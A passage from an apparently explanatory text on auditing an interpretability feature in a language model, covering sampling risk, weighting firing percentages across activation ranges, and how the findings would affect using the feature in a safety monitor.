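| Generated examples | Seven of eight are about tablets and one is about fertilizer per hectare; in a follow-up test, the feature fires in 12 of 50 natural passages about fertilizer |
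| Remaining risk | A function that makes up 3% of any one range has a 5% chance of being absent from the sample |

The percentages for each range need to be weighted by that range's share of the firings. Drug doses then account for 0.15 × 96% + 0.35 × 70% + 0.50 × 10%, or about 44% of all firings. Recipes account for another 16%, and 40% remain unexplained. A simple average of the three samples would give 59% for drug doses, because it would count the weak range as a third of the firings instead of half.

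The record would change how the researcher uses the feature. A threshold of 6 would remove nearly all the recipes, but also many real doses. The monitor would need a second feature for insulin, and the researcher might train a probe instead because of the gap on paraphrases. The firings on overdose questions could matter most for safety, although the original label doesn't mention them.

Someone browsing a dictionary for features about medicine would need only the first line of each record. If a person spent an hour on each full record, a million features would take about 500 working years. Language models can do much of the sorting and testing, but a person should still read the unexplained firings of any feature that a safety measure depends on.
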